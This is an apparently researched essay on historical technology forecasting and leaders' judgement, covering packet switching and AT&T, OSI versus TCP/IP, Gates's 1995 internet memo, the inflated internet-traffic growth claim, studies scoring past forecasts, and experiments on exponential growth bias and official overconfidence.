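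Vint Cerf, who later helped design the internet's protocols, gives a different account in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 50, Issue 6* (2024), where he says the agency told Baran to "buzz off". Baran was closer to the events, though he was recalling them more than twenty years later. Either way, Baran seems to have been right about the agency. Larry Roberts, who ran the next attempt, told Norberg in an interview that the agency's people booed and hissed at his speeches and insisted that the switches would run out of memory. The delay was also short, because Roberts had a packet network running by the end of 1969.

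### Disbelief and monopoly

Baran told O'Neill that Jack Osterman, an AT&T manager, had put the company's two objections most honestly. Osterman said that the network couldn't possibly work, and that even if it could, AT&T would not permit the "creation of a competitor to ourselves".

The first objection was mostly sincere rather than a cover for the second. RAND's own communications specialists, who had no monopoly to protect, also thought at first that Baran was talking nonsense, and so did the officials who heckled Roberts. The digital engineers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, understood Baran easily, although they worked for the monopoly. He recalled an evening at the house of Edward David, a Bell Labs director, who tried to interpret between him and AT&T's chief engineer by putting Baran's ideas almost in terms of equipment part numbers. People's training predicted their reaction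 better than their employer did. AT&T employed engineers who understood the idea, but its headquarters dismissed them as impractical.

AT&T's monopoly explains actions that doubt about the technology alone does not. By Baran's account, AT&T refused to build the network even when the Air Force offered to pay for it. A company that merely doubted the technology could have taken the money and let the customer bear the risk. AT&T also withheld the maps RAND needed to work out how vulnerable the telephone system was. Because almost nothing could connect to that system without AT&T's permission, its disbelief mattered much more than an ordinary supplier's would have.

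AT&T had a respectable reason for caution. Anything it added had to work with equipment already installed across the country, so it replaced parts one for one instead of redesigning the whole system. That was a good reason not to convert the telephone system to packets in 1965, but it did not justify telling the Air Force that packets were impossible. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from Baran, and AT&T's managers might have described the meetings differently.

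### The ARPANET, offered and declined

Roberts worked at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon research office, and built the ARPANET so that researchers could use one another's computers. Baran's reports influenced its design, but it was not built to survive a nuclear war. Roberts said the computer scientists he funded would have voted against the network because they didn't want outsiders using up their machines' capacity. He had the technical knowledge and the budget, so he went ahead. History of Computer Communications' *Commercializing Arpanet 1972* puts the total cost over the first four years at about $10 million, roughly 1 per cent of ARPA's spending.

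ARPA had no legal authority to run a communications service, so in 1971 Roberts looked for someone to take over the network. AT&T refused, though sources disagree about what it was asked to do. Roberts wrote in 1978 that ARPA had asked AT&T to take over part of the network and offer packet switching to the public. He later said that AT&T's Washington office had been excited about the revenue from leased lines, but that a large committee studied the idea and Bell Labs found it "not compatible with the plan". Cerf (2019), in *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways*, believes AT&T was only invited to take part.

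By then technical disbelief was a poor excuse, since the network was running and anyone could see it. *The Backbone* (2018), a history of the internet, offers the more sympathetic explanation that running the ARPANET was a different business from AT&T's. AT&T's managers saw themselves as responsible for a complete service from one telephone to another, while the ARPANET's designers wanted a network that only carried data and thought the content was none of AT&T's business.

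Packet switching was also a small business. Telenet, the packet-switching company that Roberts left ARPA to run, sold for about $58 million in 1979, when AT&T's annual revenue was over $40 billion. A manager who had turned down the ARPANET in 1971 could have felt vindicated by that price. Some computer people already disagreed. In *What if?* (1981), a Usenet contributor, eagle!wdr, proposed a moment of silence for the wisdom and foresight of AT&T's leaders. The ARPANET had passed in 1975 to the Defense Communications Agency, which Baran had thought unfit to build such a network.

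### Governments choose the wrong standard

In the 1980s many officials saw that computer networks would matter, but they backed a set of standards that lost. Computers from different makers could not easily exchange data, and a customer who bought one maker's network was stuck with it. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules that would let any computer exchange data with any other. Meanwhile, ARPA had paid for TCP/IP, a simpler set of rules for joining separate networks together, and switched the ARPANET to it on 1 January 1983.

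Governments chose OSI. In 1985 a committee of the US National Research Council advised the Pentagon to adopt OSI's transport standard alongside TCP and eventually in its place. European Community rules of 1986 required public bodies to specify international standards when they bought computer systems, and Britain drew up its own profile of OSI standards for government purchasing. In August 1990 the American government made OSI compulsory for federal agencies buying new network products.

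But TCP/IP already worked. From 1983 the University of California at Berkeley distributed it with its version of the Unix operating system, which many computer science departments used, and the National Science Foundation chose it for a national academic network. The internet grew from about 1,000 computers in 1984 to more than 300,000 by late 1990. Meanwhile, the OSI committees were still settling disputes between computer makers and telephone companies. One was over whether a network should set up a fixed path before sending data, much the same argument Baran had had with AT&T. Many agencies bought OSI software to comply with the rule but kept using TCP/IP. The federal government dropped the requirement in 1995.

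Choosing OSI was defensible in 1985. OSI had the support of nearly every large manufacturer and belonged to no single country or company, and even some users of TCP/IP regarded TCP/IP as a stopgap. By 1990 the choice was much harder to defend, because officials could have counted the computers using each set of standards. They had judged the standards by their completeness and endorsements, but a network's value depends largely on how many people already use it. The mistake probably did less harm than refusing to build networks would have, since OSI left behind some useful parts, including the format of the certificates that secure websites still use.

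### Gates and the tidal wave

By 1994 TCP/IP had spread far enough to surprise Microsoft, the largest maker of software for personal computers. Its chief executive, Bill Gates, wrote the memo "The Internet Tidal Wave" on 26 May 1995, after about eighteen months of warnings from his staff. According to Thurrott's *Programming Windows*, the warnings began in late 1993, when Rob Glaser said that Gates's plan for a private online service was like "building the last minicomputer". In January 1994 the engineer J. Allard told senior managers in *Windows* (1994) that two more computers joined the internet every minute, and urged them to make Windows the best way to use it. Three weeks later Steven Sinofsky, stranded at Cornell University by bad weather, found that computing there had changed radically within a year. His draft memo to Gates, *Computing at Cornell and the Internet* (1994), described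 a campus that had adopted TCP/IP everywhere and ran mostly free software.

Gates appears to have changed his mind about the internet gradually, although the usual story is that he ignored all this and then converted overnight. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 26th* says that he realised his company had "missed the boat". But in *Windows 4 as Internet interface* (1994), a mailing-list contributor, designa, describes hearing Gates speak in Anaheim in April 1994, less than three months after Allard's memo. Gates promised to build TCP/IP into the next version of Windows and showed a test version fetching files over the internet. In his own memo, he wrote that he had gone through "several stages" of raising his estimate of the internet's importance.

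In 1994 Gates had not grasped that the web might make Windows itself matter less. The memo includes two pieces of evidence for this. He had browsed for ten hours and found almost no files in Microsoft's formats, and Netscape, founded only the year before, had about 70 per cent of browser use. That share let Netscape decide which new features the web would have. If programmers began writing for the browser, customers would have less reason to care which operating system they used. The next day one of his employees, Ben Slivka, made the point more bluntly in his own memo, predicting that the web would rival and even surpass Windows. In *The Web is the Next Platform* (2017), Slivka recalls that Gates and his colleagues "were not delighted" to hear this a few months before Windows 95 went on sale.

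Microsoft then moved fast, releasing its first browser, Internet Explorer, that August with code licensed from another company. It later gave the browser away as part of Windows. Within about three years, Internet Explorer had overtaken Netscape. The Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1998, and the memo came to light in that case, according to 1995 Blog's *25 years on Bill Gates internet tidal wave memo* (2020). The courts eventually found that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly.

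Eighteen months is a short delay compared with the US Navy's fourteen years over radar, and Gates had time to recover because Microsoft controlled the software on most of the world's new computers. AT&T's position had protected it in the same way for much longer. The warnings about the internet also look clearer now than they did then, because nobody reprints the memos that promoted interactive television. Microsoft and many other large companies were spending heavily on it in 1994, and it had persuasive advocates too, but it came to very little.

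### Doubling every 100 days

Within a few years of Gates's memo, expecting too much of the internet had become a more expensive mistake than expecting too little. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce's report *The Emerging Digital Economy* repeated an estimate that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Two years later Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a book that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999.

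Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, collected what traffic figures he could find. In *Internet growth*, he put the real growth rate at about 100 per cent a year, or one doubling, which he still considered unprecedented. A doubling every 100 days would have multiplied traffic by 2^(365/100), or about 12.5, each year, and the gap between the two totals would have widened as growth compounded.

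| Time between doublings | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.5 times | 158 times | 1,980 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |

Anyone could have worked out from public information that the higher rate could not last. Even if the number of internet users had grown fivefold in three years, each would have had to send and receive about 400 times as much data. Most people at home used telephone modems that had hardly got faster, so someone who spent half an hour a day online at the start would have needed 200 hours a day by the end. Universities and offices had faster lines, but not enough to close the gap. People tend to underestimate compound growth, and many who repeated the claim may never have worked out what it implied.

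Odlyzko also traced the number's origin in a 2010 message to network operators headed *off-topic*. The Commerce Department had credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers and by then part of the telephone company WorldCom. The department cited a paper by Inktomi, a software company, which in turn named UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) found a different footnote, which cited a telephone interview with someone at a market-research firm, and neither source was a measurement of traffic.

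Odlyzko explained in a later message that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore said UUNET's capacity was doubling every 100 days. Capacity is the amount of traffic a network can carry, and a company can keep doubling it for as long as it can raise the money. But people took the figure to mean that traffic across the whole internet was growing that fast, so they treated one company's expansion as evidence that every other company needed to build.

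The claim had once been roughly true. CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, acknowledged that traffic may have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996. But the last good public figures ended when the National Science Foundation closed its academic backbone in 1995. After that, each carrier could see only its own traffic. A carrier whose traffic doubled in a year could easily conclude that it was losing customers to WorldCom, when it was actually keeping up with the market.

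Many people had reason to repeat the number. It supported the price of WorldCom's shares, which the company used to buy other companies. Makers of fibre and switches needed large orders, and Inktomi sold software that relieved congested networks. Investment banks earned fees by raising money for new carriers, and officials could cite the growth as proof that their telecommunications policy was working. Odlyzko also had an interest, since his employer competed with WorldCom, but he showed his figures. In *Internet growth myths* he complained that there was "never any hard data" from the other side.

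Carriers laid far more fibre than anyone could use. TaoSecurity repeats Odlyzko's estimate, from *The Economist*, of $150 billion spent on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere. The 100-day claim was only one cause. Borrowing was cheap, Congress had opened the industry to new competitors in 1996, and engineers had learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, so each cable carried much more than its buyers had planned for. But a lender who believed in 2,000-fold growth would have seen little risk. At one doubling a year, traffic takes eleven years to grow as much as the claim promised in three, and carriers that had borrowed to build could not wait that long. In July 2002 WorldCom, whose executives had also been hiding billions of dollars in costs, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

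## How accurate recorded technology forecasts have been

In July 1937 a US government committee's report, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, named thirteen inventions that might soon have a large effect on American life. The sociologist William Ogburn directed the report, and President Roosevelt took a copy on a weekend cruise, according to Time's *Whither Technology?*. A list written in advance, unlike a collection of famous blunders, includes good forecasts as well as bad ones, so anyone can later count how many were wrong and in which direction.

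The committee did well with inventions that already existed. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists the thirteen inventions, which include the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, television, the photoelectric cell and the sending of pictures by wire. By a rough count, ten came into wide use over the following decades, while prefabricated houses, petrol made from coal and crops grown in tanks did less well. The committee also asked useful questions about consequences. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary, it wondered whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus workers to northern and western cities, as the machine later helped to do.

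The committee's list of thirteen omitted radar, nuclear energy, the jet engine, antibiotics and the electronic computer, all of which arrived within about ten years. The committee could not fairly be expected to include nuclear energy, since chemists discovered fission the next year, or radar, which the Navy was keeping secret. But Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in 1930 and Alan Turing had published the idea of a universal computing machine in 1936.

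The committee also had a rule about timing that proved unreliable. It studied 19 important inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913, and found an average of 24 years from the first working model or patent to practical use, 14 more to commercial success and another 12 to important use. On that schedule, an invention of the 1930s would not matter much until the 1980s. But fission took less than seven years from discovery to bomb. Allen (1952), in *The Big Change*, thought that wartime spending had compressed perhaps a generation's work on the atom into under five years, and penicillin was similarly rushed after a decade of neglect.

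The chemist Thomas (2014), in *Foresight, Unpredictability & Chance in Chemistry & Cognate Subjects*, uses the 1937 exercise to support a colleague's claim that even experts can't usually see more than three years ahead in their own fields. That seems too harsh, since most items on the list succeeded. The committee was good at judging inventions it knew about but much worse at predicting which others would appear.

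### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to rate each one independently for his 2002 paper, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* The scale ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the hundred did. The judges gave good ratings to "pervasive business use of computers" and poor ones to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

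Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, checks this reading of their confidence against a second list in the book, of 25 less likely innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83 per cent, so they should have considered everything on the main list likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that their calibration was very poor, though he concedes that they also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

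Nearly all of the errors in these forecasts were overestimates, but almost no other error was possible in a list of this kind, because a forecast that something will exist by 2000 is wrong only if it doesn't exist by then.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50 per cent. Albright points to steady trends in the underlying technology and to falling costs, which let more people experiment. Darwin and Hartree had a harder task when they made their early estimates that a handful of computers would serve a whole country, because they were guessing a quantity before there was a trend to extend. Kahn and Wiener predicted only that business use would be pervasive, which would have been correct whether companies bought a hundred thousand computers or a hundred million.

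### Too early as often as too late

Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013) compared forecast dates with actual ones in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, which grew out of work by a consulting firm, the Tauri Group, for the Pentagon's research office. The firm's analysts took 300 technology forecasts from published documents and checked whether and when each event had happened. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when something would happen, and expert opinion was best at predicting whether it would. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the reasons could not be determined from the data.

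The even split is the best evidence so far against a general tendency to underestimate. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found much the same in a larger study of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, chose the documents, and Mullins's firm extracted 769 forecasts from 16 of them, on subjects from population to space technology. The firm's analysts could verify 435. They counted a forecast as successful if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 35 per cent succeeded. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, with 47 successes out of 128.

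For the statistical tests, Mullins dropped twelve forecasts with extreme errors. These are the results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare:

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Event had happened at all | Average timing of those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 19 | 6.3 years earlier than forecast |
| Scenarios | 128 | 31% | 64 | 0.8 years earlier |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 63 | 1.4 years earlier |
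| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 25 | 0.4 years earlier |
| Numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 52 | 0.6 years later |

The last column leaves out events that never happened. The events that did happen came about six years earlier than the experts forecast, which makes the experts look too pessimistic. But two thirds of what they forecast had not happened at all. The six-year gap may also be partly an artefact, because some forecasts described things that already existed. One predicted a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, but armies had been using the bazooka since 1942.

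The experts' low score is also weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because all but one of their forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. The fault may lie with that group rather than with expert opinion in general. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), RAND asked participants to name breakthroughs that were feasible within 50 years and urgently needed, which probably encouraged some wishful thinking.

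The test Mullins used could show only whether a method did worse than random guessing, so it could not support the conclusion that every method did better. Guessing would have succeeded 21 per cent of the time, and the experts scored below that. Surprisingly, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did as well as those for ten, partly because the scoring rule allowed larger errors on longer forecasts. A 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still pass, while a ten-year forecast could miss by only three.

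Kott and Perconti (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected forecasts from the 1990s of the military technology of about 2020, and expert assessors judged them using published information. Overall accuracy was "quite high", and forecasts were more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have physical effects. The laboratory had some interest in this result, because Kott and Perconti argued that such forecasts could help manage long-term research spending. Still, three separate groups of scorers have now found information technology the easiest to forecast.

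### How far to trust the scores

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study and then advised against drawing major conclusions from it. In a review for Open Philanthropy, he gives seven reasons why past forecasts teach so little. Many are too vague to score. One from 1964 said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether the internet fits that description depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. The 1937 committee said that air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities within a generation, which would be true whatever happened. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the figures needed to check them.

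Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so no one can measure their calibration. Someone who was right half the time was well calibrated if they claimed to be 50 per cent sure, but overconfident if they claimed 90. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll taken at the time or a simple extension of the trend, so a forecaster can score well by predicting only easy things. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and Mullins used for comparison. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. Since these studies were not experiments, they can't show why one set of forecasts beat another.

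His last reason is that old forecasts may differ too much from the ones people need now. He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments avoided most of the other problems, but most questions in the larger tournament were about events only one to six months ahead.

The same forecasts can also receive very different scores. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* finds that many of the 1964 study's predictions came true, including artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation. Mullins, who also required the dates to be right, passed only about one in six of them. A success rate therefore means little without its scoring rule, and it would be a mistake to compare Albright's 45 per cent with Mullins's 37 per cent for technology as if both measured the same skill.

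### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, disagreed mainly about how to score predictions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022), Karnofsky argued that past futurists had done tolerably well with casual predictions, and that this was a reason to give some weight to modern long-range forecasts, whose authors state probabilities and train themselves in calibration. He relied partly on a study he had commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research, which scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke.

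Luu worked from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions strictly as written. Several had made too few clear predictions to score. The business writer Patrick Dixon did best, with 10 per cent correct. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86 per cent, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7 per cent. Luu thought these people extended exponential trends without understanding what drove them. For instance, Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would get cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

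Karnofsky called Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". Karnofsky's evidence included a project in which volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). He reported that 12 per cent of the predictions were true, but Luu pointed out that this was the share of individual votes for "true", and that volunteers had skipped whichever questions they liked. When Luu looked at the average rating for each prediction, 3 of the 105 rounded to "true" and 32 rounded to "false".

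Luu's method is also harsh. If eight of ten volunteers call a prediction true and two call it false, the average is (8 × 1 + 2 × 5)/10, or 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true", and Luu does not count that as a success. But averaging makes it equally hard for a prediction to be rated plainly false, and ten times as many were still rated plainly false as plainly true. Luu has the better case on Kurzweil, but a weaker one against the science-fiction writers. They scored significantly higher than his futurists even after he removed credit for near misses, although he thought many of their predictions were too vague to grade.

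The credit a near miss deserves depends on how a leader will use the forecast. A forecast that is off by ten years can still help a leader choose which fields to watch, but deciding when to build a factory requires the right year.

### Forecasters are not leaders

Luu also included a few leaders. He thought Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives of the 1990s had pictured the future much better than the futurists because they understood the technology in detail and had good information. But their memos gave no dates he could score, and he chose the memos from memory because he already knew they were good. Steve Ballmer, who later succeeded Gates, had equally good information but said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

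Most of the other people in these studies were futurists, committees and agency staff, who did not have to commit money based on their forecasts. Their scores measure how well people predict technology, which is only part of a leader's job. The National Research Council argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to a better decision than people would have made without it, even if it proves inaccurate. The fear of a German atomic bomb was an inaccurate forecast, but it led American officials to start funding measurements they needed anyway.

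No scored list of forecasts includes the technologies that nobody thought to forecast, and each of those is an underestimate. Counting them would offset, by an amount nobody can measure, the overestimates from forecasts of technologies that never arrived. The even split in Fye's dates therefore shows that forecasters have no general tendency to predict too late a date for the technologies they think of, but it doesn't show whether they think of enough technologies.

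### Two searches for foresight

Two groups concerned about the risks of advanced AI have looked for cases in which powerful people dealt with comparable risks. In 2013 Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled such risks. They drew up six points of comparison, including the threat's unpredictable timing, the world's lack of experience with it, and the need for careful preparation and international cooperation to achieve a good outcome.

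Few of the cases MIRI examined closely resembled the risk from advanced AI. It set aside climate change and geomagnetic storms, largely because it thought their expected damage was much smaller, and found the eradication of smallpox only somewhat similar. The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match, and MIRI took it as a small reason to worry that policy-makers would handle AI badly. Sinick looked only briefly at cyberwarfare, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the Cuban missile crisis. MIRI described the findings as initial and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. They also provide little evidence about how leaders judge new technologies, because hardly any of the cases were mainly about a new technology.

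In 2020, the research group AI Impacts searched for people who had tried to head off a severe and complex problem at least a decade in advance. To count as prescient, they had to have acted without wide scientific concern, experience of similar events or feedback on whether their efforts were working. Szilard's attempt to keep his chain-reaction patent secret is the kind of action that might qualify. The group's *Preliminary Survey of Prescient Actions* followed up 20 leads and found no clear examples, though six might hold up under further study. The group spent only 10 to 20 hours looking, too little to show that such foresight is rare. Its definition also left out leaders who acted well on shorter notice, such as Strauss, who pressed for a way to detect Soviet nuclear tests two years before the first one took place.

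## Experiments on leaders' judgement

Records of past decisions cannot show what a leader would have done with less power, or if the same evidence had been presented differently. Experimenters can test this by giving two groups the same question and changing one detail. They have looked for several errors that might explain the earlier cases, including underestimating steady percentage growth, being too sure of an answer and ignoring advice. But most participants were students or members of the public, and none of the main experiments asked leaders to judge the future of a new technology.

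### Ten doublings

Exponential growth bias, the underestimation of compound growth, can produce very large errors. Suppose a machine's speed starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After five years it has doubled ten times and reached 1,024. Someone who watches the first year sees the speed rise from 1 to 4. If they expect it to gain another 3 every year, they will predict a speed of 16 after five years, which is 1/64 of the actual speed.

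Updating the forecast every year only partly solves the problem. The last column of the table shows what a person would predict for year 5 by extending the latest year's increase.

| End of year | True speed | Straight line from the first year | Updated forecast for year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 52 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 | 160 |
| 4 | 256 | 13 | 448 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 | 1,024 |

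With a year to go, the updated forecast is still less than half the true figure.

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment on how people underestimate exponential growth in 1975. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people an index of air pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for the level five years later if nobody stopped the growth. Each figure is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In some versions of the task, 90 per cent of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Participants did no better when they estimated each year in turn or when they saw a curve.

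Leaders often see trends as graphs, but participants in a 1975 experiment underestimated exponential growth more when they saw a graph than when they saw numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the participants' answers with a simple model in which people notice growth but apply only a fraction of the true exponent. For most participants, the fraction was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with a graph. With no other adjustment, a person would expect the experiment's index to rise from 148 to about 400 after reading the numbers, but only to about 180 after looking at the graph.

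Teichman and Zamir report a 2022 critique of the 1975 experiment by Hanjo Hamann, who pointed out that the numbers did not follow a true exponential function and that air pollution need not grow exponentially. A participant who expected the pollution to level off was not necessarily making a mistake. But other researchers have since found the bias many times, in studies of savings, inflation, economic growth and duckweed spreading over a pond.

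Training reduces people's errors in estimating compound growth but does not eliminate them. Econlib (2009), an economics website, quotes a study by Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer in which people estimated total economic growth over several years. The correct answer was about 239 per cent. Around nine in ten participants guessed too low, and only 10–15 per cent gave an answer between half and double the correct figure. Teichman and Zamir add that about a third had multiplied the annual rate by the number of years. Advanced economics and business students with relevant coursework made the same kind of error, but smaller. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, tested a representative sample of Americans, rewarding accurate answers, and estimated that about a third of people ignored compounding completely.

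The bias also seems to affect real financial decisions. Suppose a shop lends $1,000 and asks for twelve monthly payments of $100. The extra $200 looks like 20 per cent interest, but the true annual rate is about 35 per cent, because the borrower owes less each month. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households more prone to this kind of error borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. This is a correlation, so an unmeasured trait might explain part of it.

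None of the participants in these studies were chosen for holding high office. Teichman and Zamir argue that the bias helps explain why many governments responded late to the COVID-19 pandemic, and they want institutions that rely more on mathematical models and less on politicians' intuition. Their argument is plausible, but a minister with a staff of modellers does not have to rely on intuition, and governments had other reasons to delay, such as the cost of closing businesses.

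### Correcting the bias

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three online studies with members of the American public. The researchers ran them in the second half of March 2020, when many people were following the exponential growth in coronavirus cases. In the first study, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7 per cent, and conservatives did so more than liberals. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, so they were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

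Amara's law describes the same pattern, in which people expect too much early and too little later. People who assume linear growth might therefore make both errors even without early hype from inventors. The study supports this idea only loosely, because participants were estimating recent case counts, not the effects of an invention.

In the second study, Lammers and colleagues warned half the participants that people tend to imagine steady growth, and told them that cases were doubling every three days. These participants' guesses followed the true curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more. However, the other group was not told the doubling time, so that fact may have helped more than the warning did.

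The third study removed that problem by giving all participants the current number of cases and the doubling time. Everyone estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead, but half did so in steps of three days. Those who worked in steps gave final estimates 173 per cent higher than those who made a single estimate, and they also gave more support to distancing and a lockdown.

Estimating in steps had not helped in the 1975 study. Lammers and colleagues suggest that a personal threat made people more willing to learn about exponential growth. A simpler explanation is that participants in the 1975 study had to work out the growth rate, while those in the pandemic study only had to double a number at each step.

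*Intuition and exponential growth* provides evidence for the simpler explanation by comparing two ways of describing the same epidemic. One group was told that cases were growing by 26 per cent a day, and the other that they were doubling every three days. Over 30 days, both descriptions turn 974 cases into about a million, which is ten doublings, as in the example of the machine. The median answer was 15,000 in the growth-rate group and 256,000 in the doubling-time group, with just over 110 people in each. The bias appeared in 90 per cent of the first group and 67 per cent of the second. But 87 per cent of the doubling-time group still showed the bias when asked how many cases a country would avoid by slowing the doubling time from three days to eight, the kind of question a leader needs to answer when deciding whether to act early. Their median answer was 82,000, and the correct one was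 about 984,000.

Other changes of presentation help too:

- Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Dutch students series that shrank instead of growing, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which should reach 3 five years later. About a quarter of the students extended such series correctly, and most of the others made smaller errors than people had made with growing ones, but the weakest quarter did no better. For computers, this would mean showing the falling cost of a calculation instead of the rising number of calculations that a pound buys.
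- Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, showed 128 psychology students the same growth as three, five or seven figures. Students who saw three gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven, though still too low. Frequent progress reports may therefore hide a trend that an annual one would reveal.
- A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height on a graph, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Such scales reduced the error in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, which tested 122 people during the pandemic, and again when Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521.

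Trying harder does not seem to help much. Teichman and Zamir describe a study in which raising the top reward from $15 to $75 had no effect, and another in which people with calculators or pencil and paper did no better than people without them. A review of 201 results found that financial education had almost no effect in the long run. Immediate feedback works very well, but leaders rarely get to make a hundred short forecasts of the same series and learn the answer after each. Asking an adviser how long a growing quantity takes to double would be easier and would probably help more than a course in mathematics.

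None of these corrections can show whether the growth will continue. In the experiments, participants usually extended a trend after being told that nothing would interrupt it. The people who believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had accepted a false growth rate, and a logarithmic graph would have made the trend look more orderly without correcting the error. The bias can also lead people to expect a limit too late. In a well-known puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Many people say it covers half the lake on day 24, but it does so on day 47. A leader who made this mistake about a technology could be surprised by how large it became and then by how abruptly its growth ended.

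### Overconfidence among security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to take a course like this, so the participants were senior, but most ranked well below the people who decide which technologies a country will develop.

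Each survey asked officials for the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The questions covered military, economic and political affairs, and most concerned current facts, so Friedman could mark them immediately. Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when officials were certain, answering 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

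Friedman gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If 57 per cent of the statements given that probability are true, the average is about 0.35. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

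The officials' average score was 0.28, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.25, the score they would have got by saying they had no idea. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge, and 96 per cent would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

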